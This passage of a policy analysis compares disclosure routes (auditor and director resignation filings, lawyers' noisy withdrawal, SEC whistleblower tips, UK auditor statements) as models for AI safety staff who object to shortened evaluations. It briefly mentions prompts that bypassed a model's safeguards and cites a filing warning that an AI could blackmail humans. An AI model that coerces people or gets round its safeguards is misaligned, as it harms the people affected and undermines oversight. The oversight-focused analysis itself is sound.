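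Super Micro is also an extreme case, which is why so many newspapers covered it, so it doesn't show how investors usually respond when an auditor leaves. Measuring that would take a large sample that separates resignations from dismissals. There is good reason to expect investors to react worse to resignations, because an auditor that resigns gives up a fee, while a company that dismisses its auditor may only want to pay a lower one. But a company that sees a resignation coming can dismiss the auditor first, and an auditor that expects dismissal can resign. The more often this happens, the less investors can learn from whether a filing reports a resignation or a dismissal, and the smaller the difference an event study would find.

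The effect of stated reasons is also hard to measure. A company with a harmless reason for changing auditors benefits from giving it, so investors might treat silence as a bad sign. But if most companies omit the reason out of habit, investors learn little from silence. An event study that simply compared filings with and without reasons would also be comparing different kinds of companies, since those that explain may have less to hide or be under more pressure to explain. Super Micro's filing combined a resignation with alarming reasons, so their effects can't be separated in that case.

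### Reports of illegal acts under Section 10A

Congress also gave auditors a confidential route to the SEC in 1995, through Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. The section applies when an auditor comes across information indicating that a company may have broken the law. The auditor must first judge whether an illegal act probably occurred and how it might affect the accounts. It must then inform management and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.

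Most problems should be resolved at that stage. The auditor reports formally to the full board only if it concludes that the illegal act materially affects the financial statements, that the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure will probably force the auditor to resign or depart from its standard report. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and must send the auditor a copy of the notice.

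If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the U.S. Code requires the auditor to send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, whether or not it resigns. The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to do so. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over the findings and statements in its report.

Under Rule 10A-1, which FindLaw reproduces, the SEC withholds both the company's notice and the auditor's report from the public for as long as it would withhold other investigative records. Each document must identify the company and the auditor, so the documents are confidential but not anonymous. They go to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant, whose staff have the training to understand them.

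With or without a Section 10A report, the company must file a public 8-K within four business days of the auditor leaving, and the auditor must respond to it. Investors learn from these filings that the auditor has left and whether it accepts the company's account. A Section 10A report also gives the SEC a description of the suspected offence, so it can investigate before the company's managers know how much the SEC has been told. This advantage is limited because the company usually sends the notice itself and may attach its own response.

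Outsiders can't tell from public filings how many Section 10A reports auditors make, and the section doesn't require the SEC to publish a total. The number is probably small compared with the number of auditor changes, since a report requires an illegal act, a material effect and a board that has failed to respond. Even an exact total would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean either that auditors hesitate to accuse their clients or that the threat of a report persuades boards to fix problems first. The second would be the provision's greatest success, but the total wouldn't show it. Publishing the total would still help outsiders notice a sudden change, without identifying anyone.

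### An audit firm compared with a researcher

The Item 4.01 procedure could work well for the evaluator who resigned over a shortened cyber test. Her complaint is about the scope of a test, and a dispute over scope counts as a disagreement for an auditor. Her former employer could report that it had cut the test short and that she had objected. She would then write to a regulator to confirm or dispute that account. Neither would have to publish the prompts that bypassed the model's safeguards or name the colleagues who shared her doubts.

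But her position would be far weaker than EY's. A large audit firm has many clients and can survive losing one. It has lawyers to review a draft 8-K and insurance against claims. Its letter goes out in the firm's name, so a partner who pressed for resignation need not be publicly linked to it. The evaluator has one former employer, whose staff know most of the people who might hire her next. If the company sent her a draft saying she had left without disagreement, she would have to decide alone whether to contradict it.

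A departing safety employee would lose money if her statement lowered the value of her shares in the company. The SEC's independence rules restrict auditors' financial and employment ties to their clients because such ties could affect their judgement. A rule modelled on Item 304 would need to stop the company from using her equity or a severance payment to obtain a letter of agreement. OpenAI's old exit agreements show how easily a company could do this.

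An auditor that signs an opinion on accounts it distrusts risks lawsuits and disciplinary action, so it may resign partly to protect itself. This makes its resignation somewhat weaker evidence of its sincerity. An AI evaluator who keeps quiet about a shortened test usually runs no comparable risk, so if she gives up her salary and endangers her equity to object, readers have more reason to think she is sincere than they would have with an audit firm. But they have less reason to think she is right, because no settled standard determines how long a cyber evaluation should last. Auditors work to common standards and write a formal opinion at the end, and the definition of a disagreement depends on what that opinion would have contained.

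An auditor's departure also has consequences that don't depend on what anyone writes. A listed company needs audited accounts to stay listed, so Super Micro had to find another firm willing to audit it. That firm, BDO, could make its own enquiries before accepting. An AI developer can release its next model without replacing an evaluator who left, unless a law or its own published framework requires someone independent to approve the release. Similar letters would therefore probably do less to change a developer's behaviour, even if as many people read them.

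A company has one principal auditor and may keep it for years, so investors notice an Item 4.01 filing. A frontier developer, by contrast, may lose dozens of safety staff in a year. If each departure produced a filing, the company's lawyers would soon use a standard paragraph, and most former employees would sign a standard reply. A narrower rule that covered only the people who lead evaluations or approve releases could produce fewer and more informative filings, but it would miss a junior evaluator who saw a test end early.

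Section 10A makes sure that the regulator hears from the auditor if the company keeps quiet. A similar rule could require a developer to notify an agency of an unresolved safety objection within a day, and let the evaluator send her own report if the developer did not. But Section 10A covers only acts that violate a law or a rule with the force of law, so a rule copied from it would not cover the shortened test if that test was lawful.

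## Resigning directors and withdrawing lawyers: one SEC rule adopted, one abandoned

A director who resigns in protest from a listed American company can publicly answer the company's account of the dispute, much as a departing auditor can. The SEC also considered two versions of a rule for lawyers who withdraw over a client's misconduct, but adopted neither. The first would have required that the SEC be told of the withdrawal, and the second would have required the company to disclose it publicly.

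### The company's account and the director's letter

Item 5.02(a) of Form 8-K applies when a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement with the company about its operations, policies or practices, and at least one executive officer knows about the disagreement. The company then has four business days to file a brief description of the circumstances it believes caused the director to leave.

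If the director has written to the company about her reasons for leaving, the company must file the correspondence as an exhibit. A director can therefore put her reasons in a letter if she wants investors to read them, or resign by phone if she would rather avoid publicity.

The director can also respond to the company's account, much as a departing auditor can. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007), the company must give her a copy of the account by the day it files, and must file her response letter within two business days of receiving it. If she doesn't respond, the company doesn't have to report that, as it would for an auditor, so readers can't tell from her silence whether she accepts the account.

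Until 2004, a company had to report a disagreement only if the director described it in a letter and asked for disclosure. The current rule takes that choice away from the director, which protects investors when a director would prefer to leave quietly. It also leaves the company to decide whether there was a disagreement. If the company decides there was none, it reports only that the director left and when. It doesn't have to state that there was no disagreement, though it would have to for a departing auditor. A filing that reports only the departure can therefore follow either a friendly exit or a dispute that the company has classified as something else.

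SEC staff do check that companies meet the deadline. *Director Resignations* (2025) describes how they questioned the timing of an 8-K from Klotho Neurosciences, and therefore whether the company could use Form S-3, a short form for selling securities that is open only to companies that file on time. But according to staff guidance reproduced by PwC, a company need not file an 8-K when it decides not to renominate a director at the end of a term. A board can drop a critic this way without reporting it at the time, unless the critic responds by resigning or refusing to stand for re-election.

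### Tom Perkins leaves Hewlett-Packard

In January 2006, Hewlett-Packard (HP) began investigating who had told the press about confidential board discussions. Tom Perkins, a venture capitalist, chaired the board's nominating and governance committee. He believed that he and the company's chairman had agreed to handle the matter privately. As he understood it, they would get the culprit's assurance that it would not happen again and tell the other directors only that the matter was closed.

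The chairman took the findings to the full board on 18 May instead, and the directors learned which colleague had leaked. Perkins objected repeatedly during about 90 minutes of discussion. He thought the offence was minor and that someone should have approached the director "off-line". When the board voted by secret ballot to ask the director to resign, Perkins resigned and walked out. The director who had leaked refused to resign.

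HP filed its 8-K on 22 May, with a press release announcing the resignation. Neither mentioned a dispute. HP's executives knew about the disclosure rule, but the company concluded, on its lawyers' advice, that Perkins had disagreed with the chairman and not with HP. The rule was also meant to let him reply to the filing, but he lost that chance because HP treated the resignation as ordinary and did not give him a copy.

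Perkins challenged the company's account, and SEC staff began asking questions. HP disclosed more on 6 September, 107 days after the first filing. Investors then learned that HP's investigators had impersonated people to obtain their private telephone records, and the leak inquiry became a national scandal.

In May 2007 the SEC found that HP had broken the law. Perkins had objected to the decisions to present the findings to the whole board and to ask the director to resign. The SEC treated his objections as disagreements with the company because it considered both decisions important matters of corporate governance that also involved HP's policies on sensitive information. It did not have to prove that HP meant to mislead anyone. HP settled without admitting the SEC's findings and promised not to break the reporting rules again. It paid no fine, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hewlett-Packard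 settles SEC claim over director's resignation tied to spying scandal* (2007).

A company may still choose to keep quiet to avoid immediate embarrassment, since it risks only an order a year later, with no fine. But the order settled what counts as a disagreement. In 2008 the SEC's staff published an interpretation, which PwC also reproduces, confirming that the rule covers a dispute over how a board handles a director's alleged misconduct, so a company can no longer safely treat such a dispute as a clash between two people.

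The SEC had unusually good evidence. HP's minutes recorded that Perkins had "restated his strong objections to the process", and nearly the whole board had heard him. He was rich and well known, and did not depend on HP for his next job. An AI evaluator who objects to a shortened test in a meeting with her manager may have no minutes to rely on. If the company described her departure as a personality clash, she would struggle to prove otherwise.

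The SEC described Perkins's disagreement in only two clauses, and neither revealed anything a competitor could use. A description of the evaluator's dispute could be just as short and safe.

### What investors infer from a departure

Investors seem to react to directors' departures even when companies give no reason. *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) examines independent directors who left American companies unexpectedly. On average, share prices fell at the announcement. The companies later performed worse and were more likely to restate their earnings and face shareholder lawsuits. Some directors may have left because they saw trouble coming, and in other cases losing a good director may have made the trouble worse, but the departure is a useful warning to investors in both cases.

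Open disputes are rarer, which makes their effect harder to measure. Suppose a typical share in the sample has a daily standard deviation of 3 per cent. Over three days the standard deviation is about 3 × √3, or 5.2 per cent. A researcher who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average abnormal return of −1 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, needs roughly

(2.8 × 5.2 ÷ 1)² ≈ 212 disputes

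where 2.8 is the multiplier for those two choices. An average fall of 3 per cent would need only about 24. A small sample can therefore reveal a large reaction but miss a modest one. As with Super Micro, other bad news from the same week may also explain part of any fall.

If a departure notice is informative on its own, a developer could report when its head of safety left without revealing any secrets. The notice would be a weaker warning than one about a director's departure, because safety staff change jobs often.

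### Lawyers and the noisy withdrawal

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 307 required the SEC to set standards of conduct for lawyers who practise before it. A lawyer who found evidence of a material violation would have to report it to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive and, if that officer did not respond properly, to the board or a committee of independent directors.

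In November the SEC proposed a further step for cases in which the board also failed to act. An outside lawyer would have to withdraw if she reasonably believed that a violation was continuing or about to happen and was likely to do substantial financial harm to the company or its investors. She would have to notify the SEC within one business day that she had withdrawn for "professional considerations". She would also have to disown anything in the company's SEC filings that she had helped prepare and now believed might be materially false or misleading. An in-house lawyer could keep her job but would have to disown the same material.

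Lawyers call this a noisy withdrawal, because it signals a problem without describing it. After strong opposition, the SEC put off a decision in January 2003 and proposed an alternative in which the lawyer would notify only her client and the client would tell the public.

| | Proposal of November 2002 | Alternative of January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside lawyer's duty | Withdraw and notify the SEC within one business day | Withdraw and notify the company in writing |
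| Company's duty | No public report of the withdrawal | Report the lawyer's notice and its circumstances on Form 8-K within two business days |
| First outside reader | The SEC | Anyone |
| If the company keeps quiet | The SEC has already heard from the lawyer | The lawyer may tell the SEC but does not have to |

Under the first version, the SEC could start an investigation before investors panicked, and a lawyer who was wrong would do the company less damage. But investors would keep buying shares without knowing that the company's lawyer had withdrawn. The second version would warn them within days, but it relied on the company to report the withdrawal, in its own words. A company that had ignored its lawyer and its board might well ignore the filing deadline too. The only safeguard against that was that the lawyer was allowed, but not required, to tell the SEC herself.

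For AI developers, the most useful part of the 2002 proposal is the duty to disown documents. A lawyer who told the SEC that she no longer stood behind one passage of an annual report would show its staff where to look without revealing what her client had told her. Similarly, the evaluator could tell a regulator that she no longer stood behind the account of the cyber tests in the safety report that her former employer published with the model. Officials could then ask the company for the logs.

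### The argument over client confidentiality

The American Bar Association and dozens of large law firms objected that the first proposal would damage the trust between lawyers and clients. They argued that executives who knew a lawyer might have to alert the SEC would stop asking for advice on doubtful transactions, or keep lawyers out of the meetings where they discussed them. Lawyers would then have fewer chances to talk clients out of breaking the law. Opponents also argued that the phrase "professional considerations" protected nobody's confidences, since everyone would understand what it meant. Some states' professional rules barred lawyers from revealing a client's financial fraud, so a lawyer might have had to break either a state rule or a federal one.

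Supporters, including several law professors, answered that a company's lawyer works for the company and not for its managers, so managers who hide a fraud from shareholders have no good claim to the lawyer's silence. Most states already allowed lawyers to disclose some client frauds, and the American Bar Association itself had accepted in a 1992 ethics opinion that a lawyer could withdraw and disown work that a client was using to commit fraud. A silent withdrawal might achieve very little, because the company could hire another lawyer who knew nothing about the problem.

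Both sides could be right about how people behave and still disagree about the rule. The number of planned violations that lawyers prevent depends on how many they hear about and what share of those they stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that lawyers hear about 60 in every 100 and stop half, which makes 30. If the threat of a report to the SEC raised their success rate to three-quarters, they would need to hear about only 40 to prevent as many. The rule would prevent more violations if clients still told lawyers about more than 40, and fewer if clients told them about less than that. Nobody had good estimates of the share lawyers heard about or the share they stopped, before or after the change, and most lawyers' experience was of working without the rule.

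The 2003 alternative only partly answered the objection about client confidences. A lawyer who told only her client would not break a confidence, but the client would have to disclose publicly that its lawyer had withdrawn, and why. A mistaken lawyer could also do more harm under this alternative, because the company would have only two business days to explain itself before its share price suffered.

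The confidentiality argument is weaker for AI safety staff. An evaluator runs the tests herself, so she doesn't depend on managers to confide the results to her. Her duty of secrecy comes from an employment contract, whereas a lawyer's duty exists so that people can get honest legal advice. Some of the argument still applies, because a developer that expected its evaluators to report to a regulator could give sensitive tests to a smaller, more loyal group, or discuss the results without writing them down.

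### Permission in place of a duty

The rules the SEC adopted in January 2003, effective that August, kept the duty to report inside the company. They allow a lawyer to give the SEC confidential information without the client's consent in a few situations, such as when she reasonably believes disclosure is necessary to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial financial injury. They do not require her to disclose or to withdraw noisily, and the company does not have to publish an 8-K about her departure. The American Bar Association relaxed its model rules that summer to allow similar disclosures.

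A lawyer who is permitted but not required to report can't tell current and future clients that the law gave her no choice, so those who want a discreet lawyer may hold the report against her. A duty to report would also make a lawyer's silence stronger evidence that she had nothing to report, as compulsory exit statements would for departing staff. The compromise gave up both advantages to protect confidentiality. Someone drafting a rule for AI evaluators would face the same choice between permission and duty, but with a weaker case for secrecy.

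### AI developers as listed companies

Item 5.02 now applies to at least one company whose main business is frontier AI. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, nearly five months after submitting a confidential draft to the SEC. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private. In September, Sam Altman postponed its share offering to 2027, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that it was aiming for the first half of that year.

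Other developers are parts of larger listed companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that SpaceX, which went public in June, owns xAI. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta develops its models itself. For a subsidiary such as xAI or Google DeepMind, Item 5.02 covers the directors and senior officers of the listed parent, so it may not cover the person who runs the AI laboratory.

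Weil (2023) lists the people whose departure requires an 8-K: directors, the chief executive, the president, the chief financial, accounting and operating officers, anyone performing similar functions, and the "named executive officers". The company has to publish the pay of this last group, which generally consists of the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other best-paid executive officers. An ordinary safety researcher is not on the list, and neither is a head of safety unless that person also sits on the board, performs one of the listed functions or is a named executive officer.

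A company must describe a departing director's disagreement and let the director reply, but it doesn't have to do either for an officer, even a head of safety who is a named executive. For officers, it reports the departure and its date. If the evaluator's most senior boss resigned over the same shortened test, investors might learn only that he had left.

Under this rule, the public is most likely to learn of a safety dispute at Anthropic through a director's resignation. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, holds a special share that elects four of the seven directors. If one of those four resigned because the company had released a model without enough testing, Anthropic would have to describe the disagreement and file any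 letter the director had written about it. Item 5.02 would not require any disclosure if a trustee resigned for the same reason, because trustees are not directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that the trust is designed for such a dispute. He thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The evaluator could take her concerns to a director, but the rule would help her only if the director resigned over them. A director who stayed on the board and argued might do more good, but investors would not hear about the disagreement.

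A prospectus has to describe the main risks to the business whether or not anyone resigns. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* summarizes those pages without mentioning resignations over safety or Jacob Coxon's departure seven weeks earlier, though the full document may mention them. The closest passage in press coverage is quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that people "within our organization", as well as outsiders, have raised concerns about catastrophic or existential risk.

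That is a frank admission for a company selling shares, but investors can't tell from it how many employees have such concerns or whether any left because of them. SEC rules already require a listed company to describe its workforce in its annual report, including any workforce measures it uses to run the business, such as staff retention, if they are material to understanding the business. If Anthropic tracks turnover on its safety teams and considers it material, it could publish the figure in that report without naming anyone who left.

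## Confidential tips to the SEC

An employee can write to the SEC in confidence even if their departure doesn't require a public filing. Congress created the current system for these tips in 2010, less than two years after Bernard Madoff confessed to a fraud that an outsider, Harry Markopolos, had reported to the agency three times.

### Harry Markopolos's warnings

Madoff ran a well-known share-trading firm in New York and also a secretive business that managed other people's money. The second business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. Madoff claimed to earn steady profits by buying shares and limiting the risk with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price. Senators later said he had stolen $50 billion.

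Markopolos worked for an investment firm in Boston and had no inside information. He gave versions of his analysis to the SEC's Boston office in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The 2005 version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, such as implausibly consistent returns and an unrealistic volume of options trading. He thought a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". He also considered front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of its customers' orders, but thought it unlikely.

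According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, the agency dismissed the first two versions of Harry Markopolos's complaint and opened an investigation only after the third. A senior enforcement official in Boston met Markopolos in 2000 but did not pursue the complaint. Markopolos didn't know this, and wrote in an email titled *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York* that Boston had sent his submission to New York every time. He forwarded the email to the inspector general in 2009.

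The SEC's Boston office took the third version seriously. H. David Kotz, the inspector general, described what followed in testimony printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010). SEC managers worried about offices hoarding cases, so Boston passed this one to the New York office, where Madoff was. The head of the Boston office emailed his New York counterpart to stress the case's importance, and a couple of weeks later Boston checked that someone was working on it. Kotz thought the Boston office would probably have uncovered the fraud if it had kept the case.

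The New York staff spent most of their investigation on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. They caught him in contradictions but accepted his explanations. When the brokers' self-regulatory body told them he had held no options on a date they had asked about, the staff did not follow up. They drafted a letter to the European firms that Madoff said he traded with, but decided not to send it.

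Others had warned the SEC too. Kotz counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, which led to two investigations and three examinations (inspections of a firm's books). SEC staff did not check Madoff's trades with an independent third party in any of the five. Two SEC offices once examined him at the same time, and one learned of the other's work from Madoff.

### Expertise, staffing and will

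Lack of expertise explains most of this. The enforcement staff were inexperienced and didn't grasp the significance of Markopolos's analysis. Kotz said they never asked how to investigate a Ponzi scheme, and that if they had, they would have started with independent records. In an earlier examination, the team drafted a request for trading data but didn't send it, because they expected the reply to take too long to read. Since Madoff wasn't making the trades, the reply would have been very short, and someone who understood the suspected fraud would have known it would be quick to check.

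A shortage of staff mattered less. Some examinations had no branch chief, and supervisors moved teams to the next examination to keep up the annual count. But the SEC spent years on Madoff, and Kotz told the senators that more people doing the wrong things would not have solved the problem.

It is less clear whether the staff lacked the will. Kotz's office searched about 3.7 million emails, questioned 122 people and found no evidence that anyone had corruptly protected Madoff. Many junior staff had worked hard, but they were much readier to doubt Markopolos than Madoff. Madoff told examiners he was on the short list to be the next SEC chairman. Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) quotes an investigator's email expressing "some qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst". Staff also suspected Markopolos of wanting a reward,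 although the reward then available could have applied only to front-running, which he thought unlikely.

The SEC did not always take insiders' tips more seriously than outsiders'. Leyla Wydler, a broker, lost her job at Stanford Financial Group in 2002 for refusing to sell certificates of deposit that she suspected the firm was misrepresenting. The next year she warned the SEC of a "massive Ponzi scheme", according to Common Dreams (2012). The SEC did not sue Stanford until February 2009. Her letter resembled an exit statement, and her dismissal gave a sceptical official an easy reason to discount it.

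*Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, by her lawyers at Morvillo Abramowitz, points out that Madoff had deceived experienced investors, lawyers and several other teams at the SEC. That is a fair defence of Cheung, the New York branch chief, but it makes the agency's record look worse.

The SEC's failure also misled investors. Madoff told hesitant customers that the agency had examined him. One sophisticated hedge fund professional who had read Markopolos's complaint told Kotz that it had reassured him, because he assumed the SEC would have investigated it and caught any Ponzi scheme. A confidential warning that the regulator mishandles can therefore do harm, because people who know that officials looked will take their silence as clearance.

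Publication might not have worked better. Two articles questioned Madoff's returns in 2001, and he kept attracting money for seven more years. But some private firms stayed away after basic checks. In his email, Markopolos relayed a second-hand account of a fund manager who compared Madoff's trade tickets with the public record of options prices, found that none matched, and pulled his money out. More investors might have made the same check if they had seen the 30 warning signs.

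Kotz's office drafted recommendations that would suit an agency receiving tips about AI. Someone experienced in the subject would review each tip before the agency could reject it, staff would interview the sources of credible tips, and the agency would record who made each decision and why.

### The programme Congress created in 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act added Section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act. Under that section, the SEC pays people whose information leads to a successful enforcement action with penalties above $1 million. They receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected.

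Any individual may report a possible violation of securities law, whether or not they work for the company. To earn an award, they must report before the authorities ask them about the matter, and the information must come from their own knowledge or analysis. An outside analyst such as Markopolos could qualify. The SEC pays a larger share to people who supply important information, help its staff or first report the problem inside the company, and a smaller share to those who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. It cut eight awards for delay in the fiscal year ending September 2025.

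A whistleblower can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, who submits the tip and can relay questions and answers. This solves much of the problem of questioning an anonymous source. The whistleblower must tell the SEC who they are before it pays an award.

The law also forbids the SEC to disclose information that could reasonably be expected to identify a whistleblower, including one who gave their name from the start. But the SEC may have to identify the person to a defendant in a public proceeding, and it can share the information with prosecutors and other regulators, who must also protect it. An employer could still guess who the whistleblower is, and the guess would be easier if the SEC demanded the logs of one particular test.

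SEC Rule 21F-17, added in 2011, bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact the agency's staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

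The evaluator's confidentiality agreement could not lawfully stop her from telling the SEC about a securities violation, though it might still bind her if she spoke to a newspaper. But a shortened cyber test is not in itself a securities violation. If the developer told investors that it tested every model for three weeks, her account could be evidence that it misled them. If it told them nothing about testing, the SEC would probably be the wrong agency for her report.

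### Tips, awards and staff

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two people sent about 12,000 of them, or 44 per cent. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before, when the total was about 24,980, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. The total rose by 8 per cent, while tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, from just under 11,000 to about 15,000.

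The report does not give the number of staff who sort these tips. The SEC as a whole lost 17 per cent of its employees during the year, according to Outten & Golden (2026), another law firm. If the tip staff shrank in the same proportion, each had roughly 65 per cent more tips from ordinary filers than a year earlier.

The SEC also does not publish the share of tips that lead to a case. It paid 48 people in 2025, equal to about 0.3 per cent of that year's 15,000 ordinary tips, but this is not a success rate because awards are usually for tips from earlier years and some useful tips earn nothing. In one 2025 decision, the SEC credited a whistleblower with saving its staff significant time but paid no award because it had not collected any money from the defendant.

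*SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reports that total awards fell from $600 million in 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. The 2026 total had reached $88 million by 10 August, but three people received nearly 90 per cent of it. A few huge awards can greatly change the annual total, so the fall doesn't prove that the SEC has become less generous. Bullock and Arnold count $2.2 billion paid to 444 people since 2012, an average of about $5 million each, but someone deciding whether to report should expect far less. Fourteen of the 2026 awards were below $500,000, which is less than a year's median pay for an engineer at Anthropic.

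The SEC also rejects many award claims. It issued final denials to 275 people in 2025, and Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that it denied all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of the next fiscal year. The outlet campaigns for larger awards, and a denial can mean only that the claimant's tip played no part in the case.

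### Careers and rewards

The best-known evidence on what happens to whistleblowers predates this programme. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) studied frauds at large American companies revealed between 1996 and 2004, a sample of 230 according to Fulcrum Inquiry (2007). Employees exposed 19 per cent of them, more than the media (14 per cent) or industry regulators (16 per cent). In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower said the employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

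That percentage describes a small group, since 19 per cent of 230 is about 44 cases, and not all of those employees' names became public. People who suffer reprisals are also more likely to sue and therefore to be named, while someone who reported quietly and kept their job may never have been counted. The figure is a fair warning to anyone thinking of going public, but a poor estimate of the risk of a confidential tip, which may be much lower.

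The study also supports paying for information. American law already let private people sue on the government's behalf over frauds against it and keep part of what they recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards helped expose fraud without increasing frivolous suits. This is some evidence against the suspicion Markopolos met, that a person who mentions money is less likely to be telling the truth.

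A later paper by Andrew Call and three co-authors compared enforcement actions with and without help from whistleblowers. According to Compliance Week, penalties were 30 per cent higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long when whistleblowers helped, even before the SEC offered large rewards. Whistleblowers may have made the cases stronger, but employees may also have been most likely to report the worst frauds.

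Rewards look less useful for highly paid AI staff. Let *p* be the chance that a tip earns an award, *a* the share paid, *S* the money the SEC collects, *q* the chance that the industry finds out who wrote the tip, and *L* what the writer would then lose. The award covers the financial risk only if

*p* × *a* × *S* > *q* × *L*

Suppose that *p* is 5 per cent, *a* is 20 per cent and *q* is 30 per cent, and that exposure would cost an engineer two years of median pay at Anthropic, or about $1.1 million. The SEC would have to collect more than $33 million before she could expect to gain financially from reporting. Halving the chance of exposure would lower that to about $17 million. Doubling her share to 40 per cent would have the same effect, but the law doesn't allow it. The SEC collects nothing from a warning about lawful conduct, so *S* is zero and the size of the share makes no difference.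 An AI agency that wanted such warnings should therefore focus on keeping identities secret rather than on offering a percentage.

### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In June 2024, a month after OpenAI gave up its exit terms, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's staff agreements. A letter to the SEC's chairman followed on 1 July. According to Whistleblower Network News, the letter argued that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses were unlawful because they did not exempt disclosures to the SEC. The whistleblowers' law firm cited Rule 21F-17, which also applies to private companies like OpenAI, as the Monolith case shows.

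The whistleblowers used securities law to defend their colleagues' freedom to report, and their complaint was not about whether OpenAI's models were safe. Protecting that freedom is a narrower purpose, but the SEC has the power and expertise to serve it, and its staff could judge the contracts by reading them.

The letter was in the newspapers within two weeks. The whistleblowers had sent a copy to Congress, and *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reports that The Washington Post obtained it from Senator Grassley's office. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not determine whether it had opened an investigation. The SEC normally keeps investigations confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether it was pursuing the case.

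In a public letter on 1 August, Senator Grassley (2024) told Sam Altman that OpenAI's agreements might be "stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators". Markopolos had no comparable way to put pressure on anyone while the SEC's New York office was mishandling his complaint.

The SEC's duty of secrecy did not bind the senator's office, so anyone who copies a confidential report to a politician should expect it to reach the press. In this case, publication did the whistleblowers little harm. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes the letter as representing "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, so publishing it did not name them, and a complaint about contract terms reveals no secrets to competitors or attackers.

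The evaluator's full statement would have been far more damaging in a newspaper because it included prompts and names. She could send the full statement only to the agency and copy just her paragraph of disagreement to Congress. If the agency then did nothing, Congress would at least know there was more to ask for.

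## The United Kingdom: public auditor statements and confidential notices to the FCA

An auditor that leaves a British investment firm usually has to send a statement to the company and a separate notice to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. In most cases a copy of the statement ends up on a public register, while the FCA generally may not publish the notice. Because the same auditor describes the same event in both documents, they are the closest thing to a direct comparison of the public and confidential routes.

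### The statement under the Companies Act

Under section 519 of the *Companies Act 2006*, an auditor leaving a public interest company (a listed company, a bank or an insurer) must always send the company a statement of its reasons. The auditor of any other company is exempt if it leaves at the normal end of its term, or if it has nothing to draw to anyone's attention and all its reasons are on a short list of harmless ones, such as the company no longer needing an audit. An auditor that fails to send a required statement commits a crime and can be fined.

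The auditor must include in its statement the details of anything connected with its departure that it thinks shareholders or creditors need to know about. A British auditor decides what to raise, whereas an American auditor responds to the company's account of the departure.

The company then has 14 days to send copies to everyone entitled to its accounts, chiefly shareholders and bondholders, or to go to court. A judge can stop the circulation only if the auditor is using the section "to secure needless publicity for defamatory matter". A warning that investors have good reason to read should therefore survive, even if it damages a director's reputation. If the company wins, it must still tell the same people what the court ordered, so they will learn that their auditor wrote something they will not see. The judge can also make the auditor pay the company's costs, which is a reason to write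 cautiously.

The auditor sends its own copy of the statement to the registrar of companies, whose records are public. It waits 21 days to see whether the company has gone to court, then has seven more days to file. The public may therefore wait four weeks for the statement, far longer than for an American company's Form 8-K. A court case can delay it further, since the section sets no deadline for the judge.

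The auditor must send a copy of the statement to an audit authority when it sends the original, so regulators don't have to wait. ACCA's *Auditors cessation resignation statement* identifies these authorities as the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees auditors, and the recognised professional bodies. If the auditor leaves in the middle of its term, section 523 usually requires the company to give the authority its own account of the reasons, or endorse the auditor's, within 28 days. The authority can then compare the two accounts, though the company doesn't have to publish its own.

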